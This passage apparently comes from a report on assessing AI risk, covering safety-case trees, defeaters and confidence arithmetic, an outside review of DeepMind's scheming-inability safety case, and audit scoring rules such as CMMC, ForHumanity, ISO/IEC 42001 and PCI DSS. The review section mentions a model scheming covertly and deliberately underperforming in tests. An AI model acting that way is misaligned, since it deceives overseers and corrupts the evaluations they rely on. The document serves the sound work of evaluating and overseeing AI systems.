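None of these rules can add harms that have no common unit. Ziosi and colleagues describe weighted sums as an established method that gives more weight to the hazards that matter most. They doubt that it transfers easily to the most capable AI systems, whose risks range from cyberattacks to discrimination and loss of privacy. They also find that developers tend to judge each risk separately in their safety frameworks and often don't explain how to combine the results. If an assessor can't defend the weights, it is better to add up the routes within each kind of harm and set a separate limit for each kind, so that a strong filter against cyberattacks can't make up for a weak one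 against discrimination.

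## Handling the doubts that remain in a safety case

Every total for the example assistant depends on claims that could be wrong, such as that the filter stops 95% of harmful attempts on the public chat, or that the company has found every route to harm. A safety case lays out these claims so that a reader can see which ones the conclusion depends on and challenge them one at a time.

### How the top claim depends on every branch

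A safety case is usually structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top, sub-claims that together establish it below, and evidence such as a test report at the end of each branch. In an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), the main claim is that releasing an AI system doesn't pose unacceptable cyber risk. The two sub-claims are that the system wouldn't give attackers extra help with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

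The second sub-claim depends partly on how fast the developer can react. The developer claims it can detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. It allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for switching the system off. The total is seven days only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends, which is a "side claim" that needs its own support.

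The evidence for the last step is a successful test of the emergency procedure. If a reviewer finds evidence that staff wouldn't follow the procedure under pressure, the test no longer supports the one-day claim, so the seven-day claim and every claim above it lose their support too. The top claim may still be true, but the developer hasn't shown that it is.

There can also be gaps between a claim and its evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise the published template behind this example because it attaches evidence directly to the claim about new kinds of attack, with no argument for why the evidence supports that claim.

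The example company could build its own tree under the claim that the assistant leads to at most 1.0 expected serious incidents a year. It might claim at most 0.3 on the public chat, 0.3 on the developer interface and 0.4 on the contractor platform. It would also need a side claim that there are no other routes and that blocked users don't add risk by moving to another route. The company has test results for the first two routes, but the contractor platform has no filter and an estimated 1.0 incidents a year, so the top claim fails however good those results are.

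### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a stricter method for building and checking such trees. It centres on defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as when a red-teamer gets half of all harmful requests past a filter claimed to stop 95%. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. If the testers used last year's version of the filter, this year's version may still stop 95%, but the company can't cite the test as proof.

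The developer has to search systematically for defeaters, or doubts about the case, record them and answer each one, either by showing that the doubt is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument. The case succeeds when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion, a standard Bloomfield and Rushby call "indefeasibility". This standard doesn't require certainty, so a developer may leave a doubt in place after examining it and consciously deciding to do so, but the case fails if even one known doubt has not been addressed.

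Evidence also has to distinguish between a claim and its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe compares the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true with the probability of seeing it if *c* is false:

weight = [*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)] / [*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*)]

The weight runs from −1 to 1. A filter has a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure if it is 99% effective, and a 4.8% chance if it is 95% effective. If those are the only two possibilities, 59 trials without a failure have a weight of 0.84 in favour of the better filter. The same result is equally likely whether or not the contractor platform is safe, so it has zero weight for a claim about that platform. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend making the comparison in words such as "low" and "high", because the habit of asking what else could explain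 a result is more useful than the number.

Developers are badly placed to find flaws in their own arguments. Barrett and colleagues compare them to defence lawyers, whose bias does little harm as long as someone competent argues the other side. They recommend that developers first attack their own case, then bring in colleagues who didn't work on it, and then outsiders. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a "counter-case", in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. This is easier than arguing that the system is safe, because the separate team needs only one strong defeater.

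### The doubts that stay

A residual doubt is a defeater that the developer leaves unresolved after assessing and accepting its risk. Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts into three categories. Barrett and colleagues tentatively added a fourth, contextual doubt, because they thought the original three might miss uncertainties outside an AI developer's control.

| Category | What might be wrong | Example for the assistant |
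|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness doubt | The sub-claims may not fully establish the claim above them | The company can't prove that there are only three routes |
| Evidential doubt | The evidence has minor weaknesses, often the same one in many places | One AI grader marked every red-team result, and it misses some successes |
| Interior doubt | The reasoning is valid but may not fit the way people use the system | The argument treats all requests as English, but some contractors write in other languages |
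| Contextual doubt | Conditions outside the developer's control may change | A rival closes its assistant, and people who mean harm move to this one |

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) requires developers to show that residual doubts pose negligible risk. The assessment must cover the number of doubts and how likely and serious each one is, because hundreds of minor warnings can matter even when ten would not.

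Some doubts are hard to assess this way. In the cyberattack example, the developer can't test its system for attacks that nobody has invented yet, so it promises to monitor for them after release. Suppose a reviewer doubts that the monitoring would detect such an attack within a day. Estimating how much that doubt matters would require estimating the harm from an unknown kind of attack. Barrett and colleagues expect this problem to be common with advanced AI, and suggest arguing instead that society or the system could withstand and recover from an unforeseen event. An assessor who can't estimate the size of a doubt should record that its size is unknown, because leaving it out of the total has the same effect as entering zero.

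### Doubts that count fully and doubts that count by degrees

In Assurance 2.0, the logical check has only two outcomes for a challenged claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a defeater in a qualitative method either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged, while numerical methods let confidence rise or fall by degrees.

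The two-outcome approach can handle partial controls if the company puts the degree into the claim itself. The claim "the filter stops at least 90% of harmful requests" is either true or false, and a single failure doesn't refute it, as it would the claim "the filter stops harmful requests".

That leaves two percentages that are easy to confuse. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 19 out of 20 times when predicting it before. The 95% is the confidence in the forecast, not part of the forecast itself. Likewise, the assistant's limit of 1.0 expected incidents a year is part of the claim, and an assessor who says "I'm 80% sure it meets the limit" is describing confidence in the argument. The company can often gain confidence by claiming less, for instance that its filter stops 85% of attempts instead of 95%, but it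 then gets less credit.

Herd and colleagues use a method called subjective logic, which divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If a control succeeds *r* times and fails *s* times, then in the usual version:

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

A filter that stops 38 of 40 attempts gets 90.5% belief, 4.8% disbelief and 4.8% uncertainty. One that stops 380 of 400 has the same success rate but only 0.5% uncertainty. The uncertainty reflects the size of the test but not its quality. Herd and colleagues applied the formula to a detector of traffic cones that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which left less than 0.1% uncertainty. They then increased the uncertainty by hand because they weren't sure about the quality of the data.

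Their method also updates confidence while the system is running. Confidence rises gradually while a safety indicator stays within its limit and drops at once when the indicator breaches it. This deliberately departs from ordinary probability theory so that bad news affects the safety case quickly.

### Ten claims at 95%

Numerical methods need a rule for combining the confidence in each sub-claim. Suppose a top claim needs ten sub-claims, all of which have to be true, and the assessor is 95% confident in each. If they are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is:

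0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the assessor doesn't know how the doubts are related, the only safe figure for the total doubt is their sum. Ten doubts of 5% add up to 50%, so confidence in the whole argument is at least 50%. It would be exactly 50% if the ten claims failed in separate sets of circumstances, and 95% if they all failed together. Shared failures therefore make the argument stronger, because it needs every claim to hold, whereas they weaken a stack of filters, which needs only one filter to work.

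| Necessary claims, each held at 95% | Confidence in all of them if independent | Guaranteed minimum | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 85% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 70% | 65% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 99.7% |

The part of the cyberattack example about reacting within seven days has seven components, counting side claims. Barrett and colleagues gave these illustrative confidence figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main pieces of evidence. Multiplying all seven figures gave about 20% confidence, while adding up the doubts left zero. They thought it would be extremely difficult to reach 99.3% on any of the seven components, and this was only a small part of a full safety case.

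A result of 60% doesn't mean a 40% chance of an incident, or even a 40% chance that the system misses its goal. If the contractor platform led to 0.41 incidents a year instead of the claimed 0.40, that sub-claim would be false, but the total could still be under 1.0 if the public chat led to slightly fewer than claimed.

The arithmetic also penalises companies for being open about their assumptions. If a company writes down an eleventh assumption that its argument already relied on, its score falls from 60% to 57%, while a rival that leaves the same assumption unstated stays at 60%.

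### The case against confidence figures

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve ways of calculating confidence. They tried to reproduce each technique's own example and then changed the inputs to see whether the answer stayed plausible. For nine, they found inputs that gave an implausible answer. The other three went untested because two had no worked example that could be reproduced and the third's example wasn't suitable for the test.

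A common fault was that a good overall score could hide missing evidence or evidence of danger. One of the twelve techniques used an average, which can hide both. If 20 of 21 hazards score 95% and the last scores zero because nobody has examined it, an equally weighted average is still about 90%. An average could hide the contractor platform in the same way.

The result also depended on how the analyst divided up the hazards. Multiplication has this problem too. With three routes at 95% each, the product is 86%. If the company splits one route into two and is 95% confident in each half, the product falls to 81%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

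Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the techniques worked. One team tested its method on 31 master's students, but apparently used the same data to set the method's parameters and to check its accuracy. Another asked 21 safety experts whether its approach would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed, but the two reviewers pointed out that the experts had no data from which to judge. Graydon and Holloway concluded that numerical methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

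Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 were negative about numerical methods and only one was positive.

Bloomfield and Rushby have replied more than once, mainly by arguing that assessors using Assurance 2.0 check the logic and the defeaters before they calculate anything. A claim without evidence fails at that stage, so a high score elsewhere can't hide it. In their 2025 report, they also stopped recommending multiplication and adding doubts for general use, because both give very low figures for large arguments and barely reflect how the argument works. In their new method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several sub-claims. If two different kinds of test address the same worry, the second can raise confidence, whereas multiplication would always lower it.

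They also argue that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They concede that relying on numbers led to the Challenger disaster of 1986, in which managers trusted a quantitative estimate over their engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather.

The reply deals well with hidden gaps, but it doesn't provide the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Even if a method avoids every known counterexample, we may still not know whether systems that score 90% are safer in practice than systems that score 70%.

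A further weakness is that someone has to choose the inputs. Barrett and colleagues tried using 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The panel's estimate of the probability that developers have a disincentive to shut down their systems was 67%. Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, so the figure is reproducible, which human estimates often aren't. But 50 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right.

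Assessors can best use the confidence figures to find the weakest part of an argument and to compare two versions of it. NCC Group (2024), in slides on Assurance 2.0, likewise says that numerical belief is for exploring assessments and trade-offs, not for delivering the verdict. If the claim about the contractor platform has 5% confidence and every other claim has 90%, the company knows where to work next, and it would still know if the true figures were 15% and 80%.

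### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, because that would take both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and the model didn't have enough of either. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to this safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

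Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They read the case separately before discussing it, mapped the ways the model could lead to harm, weighed the evidence, searched for defeaters and wrote three counter-cases. The team wasn't neutral about the method, since Bloomfield had helped create it and Barrett had already recommended it for AI. The reviewers also had little contact with the developer, unlike METR, an evaluation nonprofit that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

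The reviewers first had trouble establishing what the case covered:

- It didn't define "severe harm", so they used their own definition, which started at losses of $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident.
- It didn't specify whether the "AI model" included the tools, memory and monitoring around it. The reviewers' own diagram of a deployed system had eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered one.
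- "Internal deployment" could have meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it purely as research.

The reviewers also questioned the evidence. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

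The reviewers' counterexamples varied more in strength. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. This is a good objection to the assumption as worded, but the crash was an accident, and DeepMind's argument was about deliberate, covert action. The reviewers also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a software error, but that loss is less than half the financial threshold in their own definition.

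The review lists 20 defeaters, or doubts about the safety case. DeepMind had noted ten of them itself, including the possibility that the model had deliberately underperformed in tests. It called these ten important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the risks. Their most important finding for scoring is that DeepMind did not say how large the risks were or why it accepted them. A reader could see that the tests might have understated the model's abilities, but not how likely DeepMind thought this was or how much harm could follow.

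DeepMind clarified the meaning of its top claim before the project began, and the reviewers gave it a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers' paper doesn't record a reply from DeepMind to the findings. In DeepMind's favour, the reviewers found its safety case unusually open about its structure and some of its weaknesses. They also judged the case by the standard for a release decision, which it may never have been meant to support.

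Timing would have limited the review's use in any case. DeepMind intended its conclusions to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. Even a three-month review that started on the day of publication would have left only one month to act on it.

### What to do with an open doubt

An assessor or developer with a list of defeaters should start with the ones that are easy to check and likely to be right, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. The defeater about the unfiltered contractor platform is the easiest to check and the most likely to be right. There are four ways to deal with it.

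1. **Resolve the doubt.** The company can investigate whether the platform is really as dangerous as its estimate of 1.0 incidents a year suggests. It needs 0.4 or less to meet its goal. Suppose its records support the estimate. The doubt is then justified, and the company has to change something.
2. **Narrow the claim.** It could claim at most 0.6 expected incidents a year through the public chat and the developer interface alone. That would be true, but it wouldn't show that the company had met its goal, which covers all three routes. Narrowing works only if the company also closes the platform.
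3. **Add a control.** A 90% filter on the platform brings the total to 0.7, or to 0.91 if a quarter of the attempts blocked elsewhere move there.
4. **Size the risk and accept it.** The company can't do this with the platform as it stands. Its 1.0 expected incidents a year would use up the whole allowance, so nobody could call the risk negligible.

The company therefore adds the filter, but one doubt is whether it stops 90% of attempts. If a quarter of blocked attempts move to the contractor platform, the platform faces 3.1 expected incidents a year before filtering and can let through only 0.4, so the filter has to stop at least 87% of them. At 85%, the total would be about 1.07 and the assistant would fail. Since this doubt could change the verdict, the company has to resolve it by testing the filter on that platform with people who can adapt their attacks.

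Another doubt is small enough to accept. Suppose the filter is off for 1% of the time during software updates. If nobody outside can tell when that happens, the downtime adds about 0.03 incidents a year and raises the total from 0.91 to 0.94. The company could accept three doubts of this size, but a fourth would take the total above 1.0. It therefore has to add up the expected incidents from every doubt it accepts, however small each one looks.

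Each decision also needs a written record. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reasoning, assumptions and potential impact for every defeater, especially when someone dismisses a doubt. For the filter outages, the company would record the 0.03 incidents a year, the assumption that outsiders can't detect an outage, its reason for accepting the risk and the name of the person who accepted it. It should also state what would reopen the question, such as longer updates or a burst of harmful requests while the filter is off.

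## Turning a graded result into an audit verdict

By this stage an auditor may have an estimate of 1.6 expected incidents a year, a figure for each control and a list of open doubts, but the verdict can only be pass or fail. Audit schemes use different rules to turn the estimate into a verdict. A company can lose its certificate over a half-finished control under one scheme, while the same control makes no difference under another, so an assessor needs to know the rule before deciding how much the control should count.

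### No certificate for partial compliance

Some audit schemes allow only a pass or a fail, with no verdict for partial compliance. The nonprofit ForHumanity turns laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, into audit criteria. Under its *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, an auditor either certifies compliance or reports noncompliance. The EU's notified bodies work under a similar restriction.

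An auditor is liable for the final report. If a criterion calls for a "reasonably effective" filter, an auditor who passes an 84% risk reduction may have to defend that decision after an incident, but has little to fear from failing it. ForHumanity therefore expects auditors to lean towards presuming noncompliance when criteria are unclear, and it wants every criterion to have a yes-or-no answer. Such criteria also let companies work out before the audit whether they will pass.

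Auditors can also have incentives to be lenient. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on experience of auditing hiring software, warns of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the auditor most likely to approve them. An auditor who needs such clients may interpret an unclear criterion in their favor. Clear criteria make bias in either direction harder to hide.

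Whether a partial control passes depends on the wording of the criterion. The example assistant fails "a filter shall run on every route", however well its filter works on two of the three routes. It would pass "the company shall measure and publish what its filter stops on every route" once the company published its figures, even though the figure for the contractor platform is zero.

Real criteria can have the same weakness. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* derives 14 main criteria from New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software. One requires the company to disclose impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most favoured group. None of the 14 sets a minimum ratio, so a company could disclose a poor one and still pass.

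An auditor can give a pass-or-fail verdict and still report the details. The same framework requires a system to satisfy all the criteria together, but it also asks the auditor to publish the result for each one. Readers can then distinguish a company that missed one criterion from one that missed ten. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) requires a list of deficiencies whenever the auditor refuses a certificate. If the contract calls for it, the auditor can also report whether compliance is merely sufficient or "mature".

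### "Should" criteria and accepted risks

ForHumanity has three kinds of criteria, and only one of them is strict:

- A "shall" criterion is a requirement. The scheme uses it for legal duties and for protections that it considers both non-negotiable and feasible.
- A "should" criterion is a recommendation. The company can comply, or it can document that it has accepted the risk and explain why the risk is tolerable. Either is enough to pass.
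- A "may" criterion leaves the choice open. The company passes by recording what it chose, with the pros and cons.

So a company can have a known, open gap and still receive a full certificate. If the scheme said that the example company "should" filter its contractor platform, the company could meet the criterion by writing down its reasons for leaving the platform unfiltered. The expected number of incidents on the platform would still be 1.0 a year.

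This exception is sensible for small risks, since a scheme that made every good practice compulsory would fail nearly everyone. It also makes companies record decisions they might otherwise never have made consciously. But whoever chose between "shall" and "should" had already decided how much the control mattered, so an assessor should check which word was used before spending time on how well the control works.

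The manual also accepts some substitutes. Its schemes normally require a committee for algorithmic risk and another for ethics, which a small company may struggle to staff. The company can instead assign a committee's duties to a named officer who reports to the top of the organisation. The auditor may treat this as compliant, but the certification report should note that it increases the risk. The arrangement therefore gets full credit in the verdict, although ForHumanity considers it weaker, and the added risk appears only in the report.

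Measures that staff discussed but did not put into use get no such allowance. According to the manual, they are meaningless until someone implements them.

### How the US defence department scores 110 requirements

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US defence department's programme for checking that contractors protect sensitive but unclassified government information. Its middle tier, Level 2, has 110 requirements from a NIST standard. *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the scoring rule.

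A contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it doesn't meet:

| Points lost | If the contractor doesn't meet the requirement | Number of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Attackers could seriously exploit the network or steal the protected information | 42 |
| 3 | The effect on security is specific and confined | 14 |
| 1 | The effect is limited or indirect | 51 |
| 3 or 5 | The loss depends on how much of the control is in place | 2 |

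The remaining requirement is a written security plan, without which the assessor can't complete the assessment. A firm that met only this requirement would score −203.

Each requirement has one or more objectives. For most requirements, a firm that misses one objective loses as many points as a firm that misses them all. The assessor also rejects drafts and unapproved policies as evidence.

The two exceptions are multi-factor login and encryption. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Firms usually introduce it first for administrators and remote users, who are few and whose accounts matter most. A firm that has it only for these users loses 3 points, and a firm that has it for nobody loses 5. For encryption, a firm loses 5 points if it has none and 3 if its encryption hasn't been through the US government's validation programme.

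These two partial controls fall short in different ways. Multi-factor login for only some users leaves a coverage gap, while unvalidated encryption may be excellent but lacks the required evidence. The rule gives each 2 points out of 5. The credit for multi-factor login also stays the same however small the gap is. A firm whose only unprotected accounts belong to 1% of its ordinary users loses the same 3 points as a firm that has protected none of its ordinary users.

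The points therefore roughly rank the gaps. They don't estimate expected harm, and two firms that both score 100 may face very different risks.

### Why 107 points can fail and 88 can pass

A full pass at Level 2 requires all 110 requirements to be met. A firm that falls short can still get a conditional pass, which gives it 180 days to close its gaps. Section 170.21 of eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) sets three conditions, and the firm has to satisfy all of them:

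1. Its score is at least 80% of the maximum, or 88 points.
2. None of the requirements it wants to defer costs more than 1 point. The only exception is encryption that is in use but not validated, which costs 3.
3. It isn't deferring any of six named requirements, which include the security plan and the escorting of visitors.

Here is how three invented firms would fare:

| The firm's only gaps | Score | At least 88? | Can it defer the gaps? | Result |
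|---|---|---|---|---|
| No multi-factor login for ordinary users | 107 | Yes | No, the gap costs 3 points | Fail |
| Encryption in use but not validated | 107 | Yes | Yes, under the exception | Conditional pass |
| 22 one-point requirements, none of them among the six | 88 | Yes, exactly | Yes | Conditional pass |

The firm with 22 gaps is possible under the rules because 46 of the one-point requirements can be deferred. With one more gap, it would score 87 and fail. A firm that does everything except escort its visitors scores 109 and also fails. Escorting visitors is worth only 1 point, but it is on the basic list that applies even at Level 1, where the programme allows no deferral.

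A higher score can fail because the score adds up how much is missing, while the deferral conditions forbid certain gaps even for six months. A lack of multi-factor login arguably belongs among those gaps. The Cyber AB's *Response to the DoW's "Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden (RFI)"* (2026) calls multi-factor login the control with the most leverage against stolen passwords and phishing, which it says dominate the incidents that defence contractors report. The Cyber AB accredits the programme's assessors, so it has an interest in the programme, but its judgement here is consistent with the rule.

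The case for accepting 22 small gaps is weaker. They could include the limit on failed login attempts, the rule on password complexity and the ban on reusing old passwords. Each gap deducts only 1 point, yet all three make it easier for someone to guess a password. The scoring adds the deductions as if the gaps were unrelated, and none of the three conditions requires the assessor to consider how they combine. The firm that fails with 107 points has already protected its administrators and remote staff, so it isn't obviously the more dangerous of the two.

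The department can award a contract to a firm with a conditional pass, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The follow-up assessment covers only the deferred requirements. If the firm hasn't met them within 180 days, the conditional pass expires.

The firm with the login gap has a much shorter second chance. An outside assessor can re-evaluate a failed requirement during the assessment and for 10 business days afterwards. The firm must have further evidence that it meets the requirement, the change must not weaken any other requirement, and the assessor must not yet have delivered the report.

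### Gaps that the defence department counts as met

Under the same rules, some gaps don't lower the score. eCFR lists three cases in which the assessor records a requirement as met even though the contractor isn't following it exactly as written.

The first is an enduring exception, such as a piece of test equipment that can't run modern security software. The contractor has to describe the exception in its security plan, along with anything it does to reduce the risk. The second is a temporary deficiency. The contractor needs a plan for it, and has to review the plan and show progress. The third is an alternative measure that the department's chief information officer has already judged equally effective. The measure keeps its credit as long as the contractor's environment doesn't change.

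The rules treat a temporary deficiency differently from unfinished work. The temporary deficiency is meant for controls that were working and then developed a fault. For example, a contractor that uses validated encryption can keep all its points if it installs an urgent security update before the updated version has been validated. A contractor that never had validated encryption loses 3 points, even if it runs the same software and has a detailed plan to replace it. The distinction makes sense because contractors would otherwise have a reason to delay security updates. It also means that a contractor can score 110 and still have gaps, so an assessor who relies on the score should ask for the list of exceptions.

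The Department of War (the defence department's current name) says in *About CMMC* that it suspended the programme's next phase on 13 July 2026 and set up a reform task force. That phase would have made outside assessments a normal condition of many contracts. Under the department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, officials can for now require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, although the government will still carry out some assessments of its own. A contractor that assesses itself also decides whether it has closed its deferred gaps. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that contractors have doubts about their own record-high scores.

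The scoring rule has not changed so far. Pivot Point Security (2026), a consultancy that prepares contractors for assessment, still described the 88-point threshold as current on 16 November. The task force has outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Some assessors want the rule to change. The assessment firm Schellman, in its *CMMC RFI Response* (2026), asks the department to revisit the "all-or-nothing threshold", set tiers based on the sensitivity of the information, and accept compensating controls. Schellman sells assessments under more than 90 frameworks and would gain from some of its other proposals, such as accepting results from those frameworks.

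### Major and minor nonconformities

Certification of management systems uses severity instead of points. A management system is the policies, roles and checks a company uses to run some part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI. The bodies that certify companies against it follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers all kinds of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard that adds requirements for AI, such as what auditors need to know about AI.

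A nonconformity is a company's failure to meet a requirement. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. A missing signature on one of 40 risk assessments would normally be minor. If the company had never assessed the risks of one of its main products, that would probably be major.

The grade determines what must happen before the company gets its certificate. For a major nonconformity, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected the problem and dealt with its cause. If it can't verify this within six months of the end of the main audit, it must repeat that audit. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to accept the company's plan, and it can check the result at a later visit. A company can therefore hold an ordinary certificate, normally valid for three years, while several minor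 gaps are still open.

This rule accounts for accumulated gaps better than the CMMC score does, because auditors can treat several minor nonconformities on the same subject as a major one. Together, they may show that a whole process has failed. For example, each of the three password gaps might be minor on its own, but an auditor who found all three would have reason to ask whether anyone was managing passwords.

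The disadvantage is that the grade depends on judgement, and two auditors may disagree about what affects the system's "intended results". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* finds little discussion of how AI auditors should handle such grey areas and few training resources, so many learn on the job. A company facing a major nonconformity also has an incentive to argue for a minor one, since a plan costs much less than a repair.

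Like the EU's quality management standard, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company works, so a certificate may provide little information about how much risk the product carries. A company can leave out some of the 38 controls listed in the standard's annex if it justifies the decision, and its management can accept the residual risk. The company also defines the certificate's scope, so a reader has to check whether it includes the product.

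### Qualified opinions in assurance reports

Accountants have a way to report a partial result without turning it into a score. When they audit a company's financial statements, they give an opinion on whether the statements are fair. If they find a problem, the form of the opinion depends on how far the problem spreads and on whether they found an error or merely lacked evidence:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
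|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A problem is material if it could influence the decisions of someone relying on the financial statements. It is pervasive if it affects many parts of the statements, a substantial share of them, or something fundamental to understanding them. In a qualified opinion, the auditor concludes that the statements are fair "except for" a matter the opinion describes. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that they are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion.

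Auditors use the same approach outside finance. Many software companies commission a SOC 2 report to show customers how they protect data. The auditor's opinion on the company's controls in that report can be qualified. If staff at one data centre never reviewed who had access to it, the auditor can exclude that control and still vouch for the others.

A qualified opinion suits a coverage gap well because it gives credit for everything outside the exception and none for what is inside it. It also separates a control that failed from one the auditor couldn't test, which most pass-or-fail rules don't do. Under CMMC, a contractor whose good policy is still in draft gets the same "not met" as a contractor with no policy.

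Its weakness is that someone has to read it. A buyer who checks only whether the supplier has a SOC 2 report will accept a qualified or even an adverse one. The exception may also be worded so narrowly that a reader can't judge its importance. "Except for access reviews at one site" sounds minor unless the report adds that the site holds most of the customers' data.

### Compensating controls in payment-card security

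Shops, banks and other companies that handle payment cards follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Sometimes a company can't do exactly what the standard says, perhaps because an old system doesn't support it. It can then propose a compensating control, a different measure that gives equal protection. If the assessor accepts it, the requirement counts as met. The company has to show that:

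- a genuine technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting the requirement as written;
- the substitute meets the intent of the requirement and defends against the same risk about as well;
- the substitute goes beyond what the standard already demands for that item;
- the substitute also deals with any extra risk that comes from departing from the requirement;
- the substitute works now and will go on working. A company can't use one to make up for a security check that it missed two quarters ago.

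Suppose a company sends its administrators' passwords across the network unencrypted. It can't offer long passwords and account lockouts as compensation, because the standard already requires both and neither stops an attacker who reads a password in transit.

The standard allows substitutes because its purpose is to protect card data, and a company may have a good method that the standard's writers didn't foresee. The company has to document each substitute, and the assessor examines it again every year.

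A partial control earns nothing under this rule on its own, but a company can combine it with other measures that cover the rest of the problem. Showing that the combination is as good as the original requirement is hard. Few companies have measured how much risk the original would have removed, so the assessor often has to compare two unmeasured quantities. The company should test both where it can, with the combined measures running together.

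### The rules applied to the example assistant

The table compares the rules by the credit they give.

| Rule | Partial coverage | Partial effectiveness | Unfinished work | Equivalent measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForHumanity, "shall" | None, unless the criterion allows for it | Full, if the control reaches the level the criterion sets | None | Only where the scheme provides for it, as with an officer in place of a committee |
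| ForHumanity, "should" | Pass if the company documents why it accepts the risk | Same | Same | Same |
| CMMC | Two of five points for multi-factor login, otherwise none | None, though unvalidated encryption earns two of five points | No points, but 180 days to close eligible gaps | Full, if the department has approved it |
| Management-system certification | Doesn't block the certificate if the gap is minor | Same | A plan is enough for a minor gap | Full, if the company justifies its choice of controls |
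| Qualified opinion | Full outside the exception | Depends on whether the shortfall is material | None for what isn't yet working | Full, if it meets the criteria |
| PCI DSS compensating control | None alone, but it can be part of a substitute | Same | None | Full, with a yearly review |

Suppose the auditor visits the example company just before it switches on the new 90% filter for its contractor platform. The total is still 1.6 expected incidents a year, and it will fall to 0.7 once the filter is on if nobody moves between routes.

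Under **ForHumanity's rules**, the assistant fails if the criterion says the company "shall" filter every route, and the contractor platform goes on the list of deficiencies. If the criterion says "should", the company can formally pass, but it would struggle to give an honest reason for tolerating a platform that uses up its whole limit of 1.0.

Suppose "filter every route" were one of CMMC's 110 requirements and were worth 5 points, since a missing filter can lead to serious harm. A company that met the other 109 would score 105 and fail. If the rule gave partial credit for protecting the most important routes first, as it does for multi-factor login, the score would rise to 107. The company would still fail, because it couldn't defer a gap worth 3 points.

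An auditor might think this harsh, given that the new filter is nearly ready, and prefer to give the company a conditional pass with the same 180 days. The arithmetic supports the stricter rule. If the company switched the filter on at the end of the 180 days, the expected number of incidents over the year from the audit would be:

1.6 × 180/365 + 0.7 × 185/365 ≈ 1.14

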